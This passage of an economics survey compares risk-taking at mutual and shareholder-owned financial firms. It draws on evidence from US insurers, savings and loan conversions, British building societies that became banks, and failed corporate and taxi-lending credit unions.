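A significant increase at stock insurers and an insignificant one at mutuals don't prove that the two reacted differently, because the increase at mutuals may have been similar but harder to detect. Any difference could also reflect selection, if the insurers most eager to expand had already chosen stock ownership.

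Guarantees can encourage rapid growth as well as risky investments. Bohn and Hall describe selling policies as a way for an insurer to borrow, since it receives premiums long before it pays claims. Policyholders with a guarantee have less reason to ask whether the insurer can pay. More than a third of the property and casualty insurers that failed had increased their total premiums by over 50 percent in the previous two years, according to NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* (1997).

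### Junk bonds in the 1980s

Life insurers had another opportunity to take risks with other people's money in the 1980s, when they sold guaranteed investment contracts to pension plans. These worked like large certificates of deposit. The plan handed over a sum, and the insurer promised to repay it with interest on a fixed date. The value of these contracts grew from less than $5 billion to more than $150 billion during the decade.

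An insurer could profit by investing customers' money in junk bonds, which pay high interest because the companies that issue them are more likely to default. Customers had trouble judging the danger, since insurers didn't report the bonds at market prices and rating agencies rated insurers generously. In 1990, Executive Life of California, a stock insurer, had almost 40 percent of its assets in junk bonds and a triple-A rating from Standard and Poor's, but it was insolvent a year later.

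Wells, Epermanis and colleagues (2009), in *Risky Asset Substitution in the Insurance Industry*, compared 95 life insurers that had sold these contracts, using their 1989 accounts. After adjusting for size, debt and other differences, they found that stock insurers had 4.3 percent more of their assets in shares and junk bonds than mutuals did, or over $105 million each. The size of the gap is uncertain because in their regression table it is 6.3 points for an insurer with almost none of the contracts, and higher for one with more.

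The gap also depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the median stock insurer in the group had 6.3 percent of its assets in these riskier investments and the median mutual had 5.7 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the same unadjusted figures, stock insurers that sold the contracts had about the same share as those that didn't, but mutuals that sold them had a higher share than other mutuals, whose median was 3.9 percent.

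By 1998 the adjusted difference between stock insurers and mutuals was half a point and no longer significant. Wells and colleagues think stock insurers lost their opportunity as regulations changed and customers learned more about junk bonds. This matches Rasmusen's example, in which shareholders choose the bad project only when depositors can't see what the bank is doing. But Wells and colleagues didn't directly test whether better information caused the change. Mutuals also failed in this period. Todd and Wallace, in *SPDAs and GICs*, include Mutual Benefit Life, a mutual, in their list of large insurers that failed.

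Insurers with more capital also tended to hold riskier investments. A large holding of shares therefore doesn't necessarily mean an insurer is close to failure, since it may have chosen both the risk and the capital to absorb it.

A mutual can control a stock company whose managers own some of the shares, so these companies could help separate the effect of control from the effect of managers' pay. The results so far conflict. Wells and colleagues found that these companies invested like mutuals, or even more cautiously, but their sample included only 11 of them. Lee and colleagues found that they took more investment risk after the guaranty laws, as other stock insurers did.

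### Solvency around the world

A newer and much broader comparison uses the accounts of 7,444 insurers in 64 countries from 2010 to 2020. About 14 percent were mutuals. The mutuals grew more slowly and were less profitable than stock insurers, but their median z-score was higher in both life and non-life insurance.

The z-score is average profit divided by the standard deviation of returns (m/s) plus capital divided by the same standard deviation (k/s). Mutuals had higher z-scores than stock insurers because their capital term was higher, although their profit term was lower.

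The median mutual life insurer had less capital relative to its assets than the median stock life insurer, but its returns varied so little that its k/s was still higher. For example, capital of 6 percent and a swing of 0.3 points give a k/s of 20, while capital of 9 percent and a swing of 0.9 points give 10. If mutuals pay smaller dividends in bad years, their customers may be helping to steady returns, as cooperative banks' customers do.

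Non-life mutuals had more capital than their stock rivals, but their loss ratios were considerably more variable. Lamm-Tennant and Starks found that stock insurers had the more variable loss ratios in the 1980s. The mix of countries and types of insurance could explain the difference. The newer figures also measure variability over only three years at a time and compare typical firms without adjusting for size or country. They suggest that non-life mutuals' greater solvency depends on their capital, and give little support to the idea that mutuals generally insure more predictable risks.

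### The 2008 crisis

There is little evidence on how mutual and stock insurers compared in the 2008 crisis, and no count of failures by ownership like the one Balla and colleagues made for thrifts. GAO's *Insurance Markets* (2013) found that the crisis had generally limited effects on American insurers, with exceptions such as those that guaranteed mortgages or sold certain annuities. *A Post-Mortem of the Life Insurance Industry's Bid for Capital* (2015) is more pessimistic, finding that life insurers were short of capital across the industry. These findings cover insurers in general and provide little evidence about the effects of ownership.

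Rescues are also weak evidence. The largest, more than $180 billion, went to AIG, a shareholder-owned group, but much of its loss came from a subsidiary that was not an insurer. Barnes (2016), in *Did Life Insurers Benefit from TARP or Regulatory Forbearance*, studied which life insurers regulators took over and which received help from TARP, the federal rescue programme. In her sample, only insurers with publicly listed parents received TARP money. But she had excluded mutuals, partly because they don't face the same pressure to earn a return for shareholders, so her results can't show whether mutuals needed less help.

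Credit ratings offer the most direct comparison. Moody's reported in August 2009 that it had downgraded fewer mutual life insurers than stock ones, according to InvestmentNews' *Mutual insurers weathered downturn better than publicly owned peers, Moody's says* (2009). Only New York Life, Northwestern Mutual and TIAA-CREF still had Moody's top rating, and it classed all three as mutuals. Moody's attributed the difference to mutuals' stronger capital and less risky products.

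Variable annuities were the main example of a risky product. The insurer invests a customer's savings in funds and often guarantees a minimum payment. If a customer invests $100,000, is guaranteed at least that much back, and the fund falls to $60,000, the insurer owes the missing $40,000. The terms of the guarantee mattered more than whether an insurer sold the product. TIAA-CREF managed the most money in variable annuities, $322 billion, about four times as much as MetLife, the next largest. It kept its top rating partly because its guarantees were less generous than those of stock insurers.

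Ratings are only opinions, and Executive Life's were excellent until shortly before it failed. Moody's also thought mutuals benefited from having to disclose less, because the press reported stock insurers' investment losses in more detail. Less publicity may have protected mutuals from a loss of confidence without making their investments safer.

Mutuals could also pass some of their losses to members. Andrew Edelsberg of the rating agency A.M. Best said in InvestmentNews' *Mutually owned insurers escape rating woes of public counterparts* that mutuals can adjust policyholders' dividends to match their results, which generally makes them more creditworthy than public companies. A mutual could keep its rating through the crisis while its members received smaller dividends and so paid more for their insurance.

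## What happened when firms or rules changed

Comparing a mutual before and after it converts to shareholder ownership is a better test of how ownership affects risk than comparing two groups of firms. The firm stays in the same town and keeps most of its borrowers and often its managers. If its loans become riskier soon after investors take over, location and history can't explain the change.

Comparing a firm before and after it converts still isn't an experiment, because managers choose whether to convert, often in order to grow, and the firm gets new money along with its new owners. A boom can also distort the comparison, since a thrift that converted in 1986 may have made more construction loans by 1988 only because every lender did. Researchers can allow for the boom by subtracting the change at firms that stayed mutual, but they have no similar way to allow for managers' plans.

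### The savings and loan crisis

Most of the evidence comes from the American savings and loan crisis. Savings and loans, also called thrifts, had specialised in fixed-rate mortgages, and when interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, they paid depositors more than they earned on old loans. *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance* (Sharma and Banerjee, 2019) counts 118 failures from 1980 to 1982. Congress responded by letting thrifts make riskier loans with less capital, and their assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985. A second, larger wave of failures followed, and it worsened in 1986 when a collapse in oil prices brought down property prices in the oil-producing states. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured the deposits, couldn't afford to close every insolvent thrift. The thrifts it dealt with in 1988 had been insolvent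 for an average of 42 months. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* gives an official estimate of $160.1 billion for the total cost.

Shareholders took over much of the savings and loan industry in the same years. *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* (Schrand and Unal, 1998) reports that shareholder-owned firms held 30 percent of the industry's assets at the end of 1982 and 74 percent at the end of 1988. Between 1983 and 1988, 571 savings and loans converted from member to shareholder ownership, compared with 130 in the previous eight years.

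### Riskier assets after conversion

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that shareholder-owned thrifts had more variable profits than mutuals between 1982 and 1988. He also found that mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership then held more risky assets and had more variable profits than before. He had predicted this from the joined-claims argument. The finding on conversions is the stronger of the two, although managers may have chosen to convert because they already planned to take more risk.

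*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) follows two thrifts from 1983 to 1988. Both began as mutuals and were similar before 1983, but one converted to shareholder ownership and the other didn't. The converted thrift adopted a riskier investment and funding strategy only after its conversion. The strategy eventually ruined it, but it still made large payouts to its controlling shareholders.

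Those payouts make the case a clear example of risk-shifting. Money that a thrift pays to shareholders before it fails can't be used to repay depositors, so the deposit insurer loses more. But one pair of thrifts can't show how common this was, and the case may not be typical. The conversion rules barred any depositor from buying more than 5 percent of the shares on offer, so most converted thrifts would not have started out with a controlling shareholder.

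Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied conversions in New England. Of the region's 468 thrifts at the start of 1983, 12 had already converted, and another 128 did so over the following years. The table compares her figures for thrifts that converted in 1986 or 1987 with those for mutuals, before and after the conversions. It covers savings banks with more than $100 million in assets and shows each item as a percentage of assets.

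| | Mutual, 1985 | Mutual, 1988 | Converted, 1985 | Converted, 1988 | Extra change at converted thrifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction loans | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 7.3 | +1.8 |
| Loans on apartment buildings | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 | +1.4 |
| Business loans | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 | +1.2 |
| Loans on commercial property | 6.0 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Home loans | 43.3 | 47.8 | 40.4 | 41.5 | −3.4 |
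| Capital | 7.9 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 10.6 | +2.3 |

The last column subtracts the change at mutuals from the change at converted thrifts, a method called difference-in-differences. For construction loans, this gives (7.3 − 2.9) − (4.5 − 1.9) = 1.8 percentage points.

Some of the difference existed before any firm converted. In 1985, the future converters already had 1 percentage point more of their assets in construction loans, over a third of the 2.8-point gap in 1988. For commercial property, the gap was 3.7 points in both years, so conversion seems to have added nothing. Simons concludes that managers inclined to take risks chose to convert, and that conversion then reinforced the tendency. Her figures support this for construction, apartment buildings and business loans.

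When New England's property market fell, the converted thrifts lost more than the mutuals. In 1990 they wrote off 2.1 percent of their loans, compared with 0.8 percent at the mutuals, and their losses had started a year earlier. Among the 468 thrifts, 11 percent of the shareholder-owned ones failed (15 thrifts), compared with 4 percent of the mutuals (13 thrifts). With so few failures, the exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain, but the difference is in the same direction as in the record of thrifts from 2007 to 2013.

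Schrand and Unal also cite *Corporate Ownership and the Thrift Crisis* (Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar, 1993) as finding more credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay, after conversion. The pattern predates the deregulation of the 1980s. Hadaway and Hadaway, using data from 1974 to 1978, found that converted thrifts were managed more aggressively than mutuals.

### New capital and cheap shares

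The converted thrifts in New England had more capital than the mutuals and still failed more often. Simons suggests that the extra capital made the new shareholders less careful, because they expected a return on their money and managers had to find somewhere to lend it. The converted thrifts' assets grew by 30 percent in 1986. To grow that fast, they borrowed overnight from other banks and took deposits from brokers. These unstable funds reached 6.2 percent of assets in 1988, while at mutuals they stayed below 1 percent throughout.

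Managers also had a reason to convert that was unrelated to risk. Buyers of the new shares get a claim on the capital the mutual has accumulated. If a mutual has $5 of capital for every share it plans to sell, and it sells the shares at $10, each share then has $15 of capital behind it. Depositors had the first right to buy, but on average fewer than 5 percent did, while managers and directors bought 20 percent of the shares. Simons reports that the average share price of 55 New England thrifts that converted in 1986 had risen 62 percent by March 1987.

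With hindsight, Simons considers the wish to make riskier investments, rather than this windfall, the dominant motive for converting. That makes a later rise in risk weaker evidence about the effect of ownership, because managers may already have planned riskier lending when they converted.

Simons also checked whether managers had foreseen the fall in share prices. By March 1988 the average gain had shrunk to 7 percent, and half the thrifts that were still trading were below their original price. Yet among thrifts whose shares had fallen by the end of 1987, insiders had increased their holdings at 14 and reduced them at 5. Simons infers that the managers were overconfident rather than dishonest.

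This fits a weaker version of the risk-shifting argument. Insured depositors have no reason to demand more interest from an overconfident manager than from a careful one, so the overconfident manager can fund a bad plan at a low rate without intending to harm anyone. It doesn't fit the stronger version, in which managers knowingly gambled with the insurer's money, because managers who expected a collapse would have sold.

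Regulators also encouraged conversion. Kroszner and Strahan (1996), in *Regulatory Incentives and the Thrift Crisis*, explain that regulators lacked the cash to close insolvent thrifts and wanted private investors to put money in instead. Conversions brought in nearly $10 billion. To attract investors to weak mutuals, regulators let these thrifts pay dividends after converting instead of rebuilding their capital.

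This makes the rise in risk harder to interpret. A weak mutual that converted had less to lose than a healthy one, and would have had reason to gamble under any owner. Regulators also tolerated dividends, which made it easier for shareholders to take money out before a failure. Some of the apparent effect of shareholder ownership may therefore be due to the terms on which regulators allowed it.

### Which risks rose

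Schrand and Unal followed 81 savings and loans, each with more than $500 million in assets, that converted between 1984 and 1988. They excluded conversions that regulators had required or that coincided with a merger. They compared the 81 with 36 thrifts that had been shareholder-owned for years and 123 that stayed mutual.

They measured two risks separately. One was interest-rate risk, which had caused the first wave of failures. Suppose that for every $100 of assets, a thrift has $40 of deposits and $25 of loans whose rates will change within a year. The $15 difference is its one-year gap. If interest rates rise by two points, the thrift pays an extra 80 cents a year on the deposits and earns an extra 50 cents on the loans, so it loses 30 cents. A thrift can shrink the gap by making more adjustable-rate loans, or offset it with derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when rates move.

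After converting to shareholder ownership, thrifts reduced their interest-rate risk. They immediately began using more derivatives, and within about five quarters their interest-rate gap, adjusted for derivatives, was close to that of established shareholder-owned thrifts. They would have needed about nine quarters to reach that level by changing only their loans and deposits.

Credit risk also rose, but more slowly. Schrand and Unal measured it by the share of a thrift's assets held as real estate investments, a narrow measure that excludes all of the thrift's loans. Converting thrifts had a smaller share than established shareholder-owned thrifts, and nine quarters after conversion they had closed about 15 percent of the gap. The simple average rose from 0.04 percent of assets before conversion to 0.1 percent after, an increase that is not statistically significant.

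Schrand and Unal argue that a thrift can earn a profit by taking credit risk because it knows more about local borrowers than other investors do, but it knows no more than anyone else about future interest rates. A firm that can bear only a certain amount of risk will therefore get rid of interest-rate risk so that it can take more credit risk. In the published abstract, they conclude that total risk rose after conversion. In an earlier draft, they acknowledged that this is hard to establish because they measured the two risks in different units.

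A single measure of risk can mislead here, because conversion appears to have made thrifts safer when judged only by interest-rate risk, but riskier when judged only by property investments.

The increase in credit risk varied with the price of the conversion. An appraiser set a price range, and managers chose a price within it. A higher price raised more money for growth. Thrifts that chose a high price closed about half the difference in property investments within two years, while those that chose a low price showed no significant increase. Since both groups had changed owners, the new money, or the plans that led managers to raise it, seems to have mattered more than the change of ownership itself.

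Thrifts whose managers bought more shares showed a stronger combination of lower interest-rate risk and higher credit risk. Some of these thrifts began hedging about a year before they converted, which suggests that their managers were already preparing for the conversion. The link between managers' shares and risk supports the explanation based on managers' incentives. But managers chose how many shares to buy, and those who bought the most may have had the riskiest plans to begin with.

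### Conversions that changed little

By contrast, Jahera, Page and Hudson (2006), in *Financial Condition and Performance of Savings and Loans*, found no significant change in financial strategy that they could attribute to conversion. They studied 154 thrifts that converted in 1992 and 1993, from three years before conversion to three years after, and compared them with thrifts that stayed mutual or had long been shareholder-owned.

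Some measures at the converted thrifts even moved towards safety. Two years after conversion, mortgages had risen by about 1.5 percent of assets, and direct investments, which had done much damage in the 1980s, had fallen slightly. But holdings of bonds that the paper describes as below investment grade rose by 0.59 points in three years, close to the 0.62-point rise at established shareholder-owned thrifts after 1992 and well above the 0.05-point rise at mutuals. This increase is hard to interpret because the paper lists junk bonds separately, and "junk" normally means below investment grade.

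The study also counts all mortgages together, so it would not show a thrift replacing home loans with loans to developers, which was the kind of risk that mattered most in New England. Only 63 of the 154 thrifts had figures for the third year.

These conversions may have been less dangerous for two reasons. All but one of a similar group of thrifts that converted in those years were well capitalised beforehand, so they had less reason to gamble than the weak thrifts of the 1980s. Stricter rules had also come into force in 1989. If both studies are right, conversion raises risk mainly when the rules allow more risk-taking. That would count against the simplest version of the selection explanation, since ambitious managers presumably still wanted to convert in 1992.

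### The end of rescues in 1989

The change in the rules provides a different kind of test because it altered what owners stood to lose but not who they were. Until 1989, the FSLIC could deal with a failed thrift by selling it, closing it or giving it money to stay open. Sharma reports in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* that nearly 70 percent of failed savings and loans received such assistance. The assistance reduced the value of the shareholders' stake but didn't wipe it out, as closure would have.

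In February 1989, President Bush announced that he would abolish the FSLIC. Its replacement, the Resolution Trust Corporation, could at first only sell or close failed thrifts. Assisted rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to three in 1989, and there were none after that.

Sharma expected the change to affect shareholders but not depositors. Shareholders would now lose their entire investment if their thrift failed, so they had a new reason to be careful. A mutual's depositors would get their insured savings back under either policy. She also treated their return as a fixed rate of interest, which a successful gamble would not increase. In the simplest version of the joined-claims argument, by contrast, insured members gain from a gamble as much as shareholders do.

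To test this, Sharma and Banerjee compared how thrifts' assets changed in 1987 and 1988 with how they changed in 1989 and 1990. Their sample of about 1,000 thrifts left out any that had switched ownership or had failed before 1989. As with the New England figures, the effect is the change at shareholder-owned thrifts minus the change at mutuals.

The largest effect was that shareholder-owned thrifts shifted towards securities, such as bonds, relative to mutuals. Securities are safer than most loans and easier to sell. Shareholder-owned thrifts also relied less on brokered deposits and cut back on loans for apartment buildings, which they had been increasing before 1989, while mutuals' holdings of such loans barely changed. Sharma estimates that without the change in policy, shareholder-owned thrifts would have made another $2.14 billion in loans and held $4.5 billion less in securities.

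Some risks fell, but construction loans and direct investments in property rose at shareholder-owned thrifts relative to mutuals, and business loans showed no clear effect. Construction lending did the most damage of any category in New England and again after 2006, so its rise is a serious exception. Sharma argues that the shift into securities outweighed it. The shift was larger in dollars, but a dollar of construction loans can lose much more than a dollar of bonds.

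After 1989, securities fell as a share of assets at the average thrift by about 4.5 percentage points a year. The shift towards securities at shareholder-owned thrifts may therefore have been partly a slower decline in that share.

If shareholders become more careful once they stand to lose more from failure, some of their earlier risk-taking depended on others covering the losses. A taste for risk, or greater skill at lending to developers, would not have changed with the policy on rescues. This change in behavior is the best evidence from the period that risk-shifting took place, because ownership stayed the same throughout.

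The weak point is that regulation changed as well as rescues. A law passed in August 1989 raised capital requirements, banned thrifts from holding junk bonds and limited their lending on commercial property. Subtracting the change at mutuals removes the effect of these rules only if they affected both kinds of thrift equally. They probably affected shareholder-owned thrifts more, because the thrifts with the most risky assets were mainly shareholder-owned. Some of the new caution may therefore have come from thrifts complying with the law.

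The mutuals' response also has more than one possible explanation. Once the government stopped keeping failed thrifts open, their managers, like shareholders, had more to fear, because they would lose their jobs if their thrift closed. We might therefore expect them to have become more cautious too. But if they were already cautious, as Rasmusen's theory of managers' perks implies, they had little left to change.

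After 1989, mutual thrifts with more capital added fewer high-risk loans, while shareholder-owned thrifts with more capital added more. This agrees with what Simons saw in New England, and with Rasmusen's view that a mutual's managers keep capital for protection. So requiring more capital may not make the two kinds of firm equally cautious.

### British building societies that became banks

A 1986 law allowed British building societies to give up mutual ownership, and ten of the larger ones did so between 1989 and 2000. Six listed their shares on the stock market, and four sold themselves to existing banks.

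| Society | How it converted | At the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | Listed, 1989 | Owned by Santander, a Spanish bank, since 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Sold to Lloyds, 1995 | Part of Lloyds TSB |
| National & Provincial | Sold to Abbey National, 1996 | Part of Santander |
| Alliance & Leicester | Listed, 1997 | Owned by Santander since October 2008 |
| Bristol & West | Sold to Bank of Ireland, 1997 | Part of Bank of Ireland |
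| Halifax | Listed, 1997 | Part of HBOS, which was about to join Lloyds TSB |
| Northern Rock | Listed, 1997 | Nationalised in February 2008 |
| Woolwich | Listed, 1997 | Owned by Barclays since 2000 |
| Birmingham Midshires | Sold to Halifax, 1999 | Part of HBOS |
| Bradford & Bingley | Listed, 2000 | Nationalised in September 2008, with its branches and savings accounts sold to Santander |

Supporters of mutuals often point out that none of the converted societies survived as an independent bank, which is essentially true. HBOS, formed by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland in 2001, was still a separate company at the end of 2008, but Lloyds TSB completed its takeover a few weeks later.

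The claim is much weaker as evidence about risk. Four of the ten never became independent banks, because they converted by selling themselves. Barclays bought Woolwich seven years before the crisis, and such a takeover is no sign of recklessness. A fairer measure would be how many of the six listed societies got into serious trouble. Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley and HBOS did. Alliance & Leicester sold itself at a low price during the crisis, and Abbey National had suffered heavy losses on its corporate and bond business before Santander bought it.

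The societies that stayed mutual did better up to the end of 2008. The government nationalised none of them, and Nationwide, the largest, was strong enough to take over two smaller societies, the Derbyshire and the Cheshire, that December. But those mergers show that mutuals also had trouble, and some societies that never converted made large losses.

Northern Rock failed mainly because of how it funded itself. Its assets grew from about £17 billion in 1998 to about £113 billion by the middle of 2007, far faster than its savers' deposits. It made up the difference with wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from financial markets instead of ordinary savers. Much of it came from selling bonds backed by its mortgages. When investors stopped buying such bonds in August 2007, Northern Rock couldn't replace the money, even though most of its borrowers were still paying on time. It had to ask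 the Bank of England for help, and the news led savers to queue outside its branches.

Bradford & Bingley depended on the same markets, but it also had riskier loans. It specialised in mortgages for landlords and for borrowers who stated their own income without proof, and it had agreed to buy large numbers of mortgages from other lenders. HBOS relied heavily on wholesale funding and lost large sums on loans to companies, a business that came mostly from the Bank of Scotland side of the group. Halifax's conversion made its merger with Bank of Scotland possible, but that is a weak reason to blame the conversion for the losses.

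Reliance on wholesale funding is a better guide to which British lenders got into trouble in the crisis than whether they had once been building societies. Royal Bank of Scotland had always belonged to shareholders, and it needed one of the largest government rescues. Size doesn't explain much, since Nationwide was larger than Northern Rock, Alliance & Leicester or Bradford & Bingley and came through without a rescue.

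Ownership still affected how much of that funding a lender could use. British law requires a building society to raise at least half its funds from its members. By 2007 Northern Rock got only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers, so it could not legally have grown that way as a society. Conversion removed the limit and gave it shareholders who rewarded growth. The funding limit may therefore have contributed as much to the remaining societies' safety as their members' or managers' caution did. A regulator could impose such a limit on a shareholder-owned bank.

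## Member-owned firms that took large risks and lost

A legal limit protects a member-owned firm only from the risks it covers. Some member-owned firms have made very large bets that no such limit covered and lost, and official inquiries have documented how it happened. The most costly American failures were at the central institutions that credit unions own together.

### The corporate credit unions

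At the end of 2007, the American credit union system had three tiers. Individuals owned 8,101 local credit unions, which owned 27 "corporate" credit unions, and the corporates owned U.S. Central. As GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2012) explains, the corporates invested local credit unions' spare funds, processed their payments and lent to them when they ran short of cash. U.S. Central provided similar services to the corporates.

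U.S. Central and the largest corporate, WesCorp, put much of this money into mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors out of a pool of home loans. Government-backed agencies guarantee some of these bonds, but the two mostly bought private ones without that guarantee.

At the start of 2006, U.S. Central's own policy limited its private mortgage bonds to seven times its capital. The NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of U.S. Central Federal Credit Union* (2010), an audit for the credit unions' regulator, reports that members' deposits were almost $6 billion higher in March than in February, and that the traders could buy no more bonds under the limit. The board raised the limit to eight times capital in April, and it rose to ten later that year. At ten times capital, a 10 percent fall in the value of the bonds would wipe out the capital.

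U.S. Central competed for those deposits by offering the corporates high rates, and its assets grew by 22 percent in two years. Safe bonds earned little more than it paid on deposits, so it needed bonds with higher yields. In October 2006, its investment committee recorded, "We are taking on prudent increases in risk in order to gain market share." The auditors thought this contradicted U.S. Central's purpose of keeping members' spare cash safe and available.

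U.S. Central's managers relied on credit ratings. In May 2007, 94 percent of its long-term holdings had the top rating, AAA. By the end of that year, a third of its private home-loan bonds depended on borrowers whose credit scores U.S. Central itself classed as subprime, yet 86 percent of those bonds were still rated AAA.

The NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Western Corporate Federal Credit Union* (2010) reports that WesCorp, which served more than 1,000 credit unions, held $20.1 billion in private mortgage securities in June 2007, almost 11 times its capital. Its policy allowed it to hold 15 times its capital in AAA bonds alone. Up to 75 percent of the loans behind a bond could come from one state, and WesCorp's exposure to California was more than 4.75 times its capital. WesCorp also raised its limit on bonds issued by Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, from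 50 percent of capital in 2003 to 150 percent in 2006. The auditors found no risk assessment to justify the increases and thought WesCorp had made them simply because it was reaching its old limits.

Many of WesCorp's bonds were also more fragile than their ratings suggested. An issuer divides a pool of mortgages into layers, and the lowest layer takes the first losses. In the audit's illustration, the lowest layer is 6.4 percent of the pool, the middle, or "mezzanine," layer is the next 9.4 percent, and the top layer is the rest. Mezzanine investors lose nothing until the pool's losses exceed 6.4 percent, but they lose half their money if losses reach 11.1 percent and all of it at 15.8 percent. WesCorp had bought a large amount of mezzanine bonds, which were rated AAA when issued. By April 2009, the regulator expected many of them to lose more than half their remaining value.

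### Owners, boards and examiners

The corporates' owners were financial institutions with professional managers, so they should have been better able than ordinary savers to notice the danger. Some of them had seats on the board. The chief executive of Members United, another corporate, was a director of U.S. Central, according to CU Times (2011), but Members United still lost $308.2 million on its investments there. It had also bought the same kind of securities itself, and the regulator's auditors concluded that its managers did not understand them either.

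WesCorp's directors seem to have heard little about its losses. American Banker's *Inside The Failure Of WesCorp*, which draws on two years of board minutes, found that the board rarely discussed firm numbers for write-downs until its last meeting, on March 3, 2009. By then the market for these bonds had been in trouble for more than 18 months.

Examiners were also slow to respond. They first commented on U.S. Central's subprime bonds in May 2007, in a report that also described its investments as conservative. They asked it to reconsider its limits only after their March 2008 examination, when it could no longer sell the bonds without heavy losses. The rules capped what a corporate credit union could invest with any single borrower, but not its total investment in home loans. The regulator had warned local credit unions in 2005 and 2006 about the kinds of mortgage that WesCorp was buying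 in bulk.

The corporates are hard to explain with the joined-claims argument, which predicts that depositors who own a lender will choose safe investments unless someone else covers the losses. Deposit insurance covered at most $250,000 per account until the regulator extended it to whole balances in January 2009. WesCorp held $19.6 billion of members' deposits at the end of 2007, or nearly $20 million per credit union, so almost all of it was uninsured. WesCorp therefore met most of the argument's conditions for caution, but it was still very risky. Its members could see the high rates and the AAA ratings but not the quality of the mortgages, and joined claims can encourage caution only if owners know what the firm is buying.

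Managers' fear for their jobs did little to limit risk either, because they didn't think they were gambling. U.S. Central's investment committee noted in July 2007 that it felt comfortable with its subprime holdings. WesCorp's managers sought higher returns for the member credit unions, and William DeSarno, the regulator's inspector general, said "they just kept on seeking higher returns", according to American Banker's *WesCorp Failure Attributed to Yield Chasing*.

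### Who paid for the corporates

The insurance fund lent U.S. Central $3.7 billion in December 2008 and added $1 billion of capital the next month. This was not enough, and on March 20, 2009, the regulator seized both U.S. Central and WesCorp. U.S. Central's managers had estimated its 2008 write-downs at $1.2 billion, but the audited accounts, published after the seizure, showed $4.9 billion. The corporates Members United, Southwest and Constitution failed later.

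Credit unions that had supplied the five corporates' capital lost it, and every federally insured credit union had to pay special charges, whether or not it had dealt with a failed corporate. The table combines the initial costs in NCUA's *Second Quarter of 2016 Corporate System Resolution Costs and Assessment Range* (2016) with the regulator's end-of-2021 estimates in its *Corporate System Resolution*.

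| | Initial cost | Estimated cost after recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Credit unions with capital in the five corporates | $5.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| All insured credit unions, through charges | $4.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $4.9 billion |

Some of the difference came from lawsuits against the firms that had sold the bonds, which brought in $3.8 billion after costs. The housing market also recovered better than the regulator had expected. In July 2010 the regulator had projected a total cost of $13.9 billion to $16.1 billion, according to NCUA's *Resolution Costs Detail*.

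Taxpayers lent money but did not bear the final loss. Congress created a temporary fund in May 2009 that could borrow from the Treasury and charge credit unions over several years. Its borrowing peaked at $5.1 billion in 2012. Without the temporary fund, NCUA's *Stabilization Fund History* says, the losses would have used up the insurance fund's accumulated earnings and much of the money that credit unions keep on deposit there.

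The regulator is still winding up the five institutions. NCUA's *Corporate Capital Distribution Process* announces a further $71 million for former capital holders of U.S. Central and Constitution, to be paid by the end of October 2026. WesCorp's estate was still about $2.3 billion short in June 2026, and the credit unions that supplied its capital have recovered none of that capital.

### A loss that failure counts miss

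GAO counted 85 failures of local credit unions between January 2008 and June 2011. Together these had less than 1 percent of all credit union assets. Only five corporate credit unions failed, but they had held 75 percent of the assets of all corporate credit unions.

Before recoveries, the corporates alone cost credit unions' insurance system nearly as much, relative to its size, as all the bank failures from 2008 to 2013 cost the banks' system. The $4.8 billion in charges equals about 55 cents for every $100 of assets that credit unions held in June 2009. The bank failures cost the FDIC's insurance fund about $73 billion, or 61 cents for every $100 of bank assets on the same date. After recoveries, the figure for credit unions falls to about 23 cents, which restores much of their advantage over banks. The comparison is only rough, because the FDIC's figure leaves out other government support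 that banks received.

The low failure rate of local credit unions partly reflects how the system divided its risks. A local credit union could lend carefully to its members and have few bad loans of its own, but send its spare cash to a corporate credit union, which then invested it in subprime mortgages. The Treasury's loan also let credit unions spread the cost of the corporates' losses over years. If they had paid it all in 2009, more of the weaker ones would probably have failed.

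### Loans on New York taxi licences

Melrose, LOMTO and Bay Ridge were ordinary credit unions, much closer to their members than the corporates were to households. LOMTO stood for the League of Mutual Taxi Owners. All three lent heavily against medallions, the licences that yellow taxis need to operate in New York. The city limited the number of medallions, and their price passed $1 million before ride-hailing companies such as Uber took many of the taxis' passengers. By 2018, medallions were selling for less than $200,000.

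In 2016, when supervisors ordered Melrose to reduce its concentration in taxi loans, it managed more than 3,000 of them, worth about $1.5 billion (CU Times, 2016). This was hard once prices were falling, because few lenders wanted to take over the loans. Taxi loans still made up about 71 percent of its lending in June 2018 (CU Times, *More Aggressive Approach Needed by NCUA to Curb SIF Losses*, 2019).

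Most credit unions could not have built up such a concentration, because federal law limits their business lending to about an eighth of their assets. All three taxi lenders were exempt (Credit Union Watch, 2019). Their record gives further reason to suspect that this limit, rather than ownership alone, explains some of the safety of other credit unions.

The NCUA Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Melrose Credit Union, LOMTO Federal Credit Union* (2019) puts the loss to the insurance fund at about $765.5 million, nearly all of it from Melrose and LOMTO. The audit attributed the loss to the concentration in taxi loans, poor checks on borrowers and weak boards. A passage quoted by the trade association NAFCU describes the boards as "unresponsive to repeated issues raised by examiners." The audit also found that examiners could have reduced the loss by acting sooner and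 more forcefully. Other credit unions took over the members' savings. According to CU Times (2018), the one that absorbed Melrose refused its taxi loans, so they stayed with the insurance fund.

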